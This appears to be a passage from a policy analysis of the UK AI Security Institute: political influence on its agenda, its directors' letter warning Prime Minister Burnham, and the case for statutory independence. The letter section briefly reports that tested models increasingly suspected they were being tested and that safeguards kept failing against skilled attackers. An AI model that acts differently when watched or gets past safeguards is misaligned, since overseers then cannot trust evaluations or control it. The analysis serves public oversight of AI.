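Suppose, using invented numbers, that the institute's share rose from 20% to 45% and the outsiders' from 15% to 35%. The institute's share rose by 25 percentage points, but the outsiders' rose by 20 without any instruction, so politics would account for only about five points. This method could understate the political effect, because many outside testers take government contracts or grants and may follow ministers' priorities too.

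Dates would also help show whether politics or model progress changed an institute's agenda. Politics would be the likelier cause if the institute moved staff to hacking research soon after a minister's statement, while models were improving slowly, and model progress would be likelier if the move followed a sudden improvement in a model's performance. The two are hard to separate by date in Britain because UK AISI estimates that models began improving faster at hacking in late 2024, only a few months before Kyle renamed the institute. Internal records of rejected projects would be better evidence, especially if they included managers' reasons.

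The public evidence suggests that politics had more influence on which subjects and companies the institutes left out than on which dangers they studied. Epoch AI doesn't answer to a minister and also tracks hacking ability closely, which suggests that better models explain much of the growth in the institutes' work on hacking. But better models can't explain why bias disappeared from the British remit, since nobody had shown that the problem was solved, or why CAISI's published assessments since 2024 cover only Chinese models.

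The two causes also affect each other. A minister who hears that models can break into company networks will want more research on this capability, so some of the political pressure came from the institute's own findings.

### The letter to the prime minister

UK AISI's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build better AI without humans, a process called recursive self-improvement. They also believed, with high uncertainty, that on the current course "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

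The directors also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). No evaluation can directly measure this judgement about the future, but it fits the institute's own test results, in which models increasingly suspected they were being tested and safeguards kept failing against skilled attackers.

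Burnham read two passages of the letter aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers. He published the letter that afternoon and also wrote to the committee himself (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*). He announced a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, and proposed four principles for an international agreement:

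- people must be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong
- developers must tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks
- AI should be a force for good, and developers should keep it away from people who would misuse it.

He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027.

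The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had made AI a priority before the research institute's letter, so the institute did not change his mind in a day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Burnham said he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was written, and he said people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. His officials had presumably prepared the principles before the letter arrived. The institute probably influenced him more through earlier conversations than through the letter, which gave him an authoritative text to quote.

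Some of the institute's caution did not reach the public. A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed to the letter a statement that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, those are Burnham's own words, spoken after he had finished reading a passage that called the matter highly uncertain. He also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, and some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

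The letter is still good evidence that the institute can give a prime minister unwelcome advice. His government wants businesses and public services to use much more AI, but its own experts told him they might not be able to keep future systems under control. Publishing the letter also makes it harder for him to ignore the warning.

### Whether to put UK AISI on a statutory footing

Twelve days before the Liaison Committee hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, published its own report on AI safety, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report praises UK AISI's work but identifies ten gaps in the British system. These include no legal power to get access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reporting, and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The MPs, from three parties, pointed out that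 voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a company will act when the institute's assessment differs from its own. Byrne told Burnham that his four principles echoed many of the committee's.

The idea of legislation predates the report. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described an earlier government plan for a bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run day to day. There was still no such law by November 2026. In April, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated where people use them, with UK AISI supplying evidence about the risks. In September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration",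 without committing to any of them.

"Statutory footing" can mean two things, and an institute could have either without the other. Parliament could protect the institute from ministers by writing its remit and independence into law. It could also give the institute power over companies, such as a right to test models before release.

Ministers can now change almost everything about UK AISI by themselves, which is the argument for protecting it from them. Kyle renamed the institute in a statement, and Burnham moved it. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes the move as part of a wider reorganisation that divided experts. The Cabinet Office is now responsible for the institute, for national AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use more AI. If UK AISI found a serious fault in a model that civil servants were about to adopt, the department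 running the adoption would also be in charge of the institute.

Parliament has also had trouble holding the institute to account. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as Byrne's committee was then called, complained to Henry de Zoete that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. It did give evidence on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). A law could require the institute to report regularly to Parliament, so that MPs would depend less on its availability.

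Legal independence has drawbacks, though. The directors could reach Burnham quickly partly because they work at the centre of government, and an arm's-length body might find that harder. A detailed remit could also go out of date. If Parliament had fixed the list of research topics in 2023, UK AISI might have needed a new law to move staff to work on an unexpected danger.

An Act of Parliament does not prevent conflicts of interest either. ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, has had its own Act since 2022. Matt Clifford, its chair and a former AI adviser to the prime minister, nevertheless took a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (2026), called his plan to keep both jobs "a clear conflict of interest".

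The argument for giving UK AISI power over companies starts from its dependence on them. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argued that the institute had been highly effective but that its way of working was under threat. There is also pressure for broader AI laws. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a speaker called for AI principles to be put on a statutory footing and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that government policy was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

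A right to access would be of limited use, partly because most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction, as Byrne's committee acknowledged. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, but a company might then launch there late or not at all. A company that complied only because it had to might hand over a finished model and nothing else. The sort of help that OpenAI gave the institute in 2025 would be hard to require by law.

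Protecting the institute from ministers therefore looks like the better place to start, because Parliament can do it without any foreign company's cooperation. Parliament could let the institute choose its own topics but require ministers to publish any instruction to start or stop research, along with their reasons. Under this rule, Kyle would have had to say in February 2025 whether the institute was doing any work on bias and what would happen to it.
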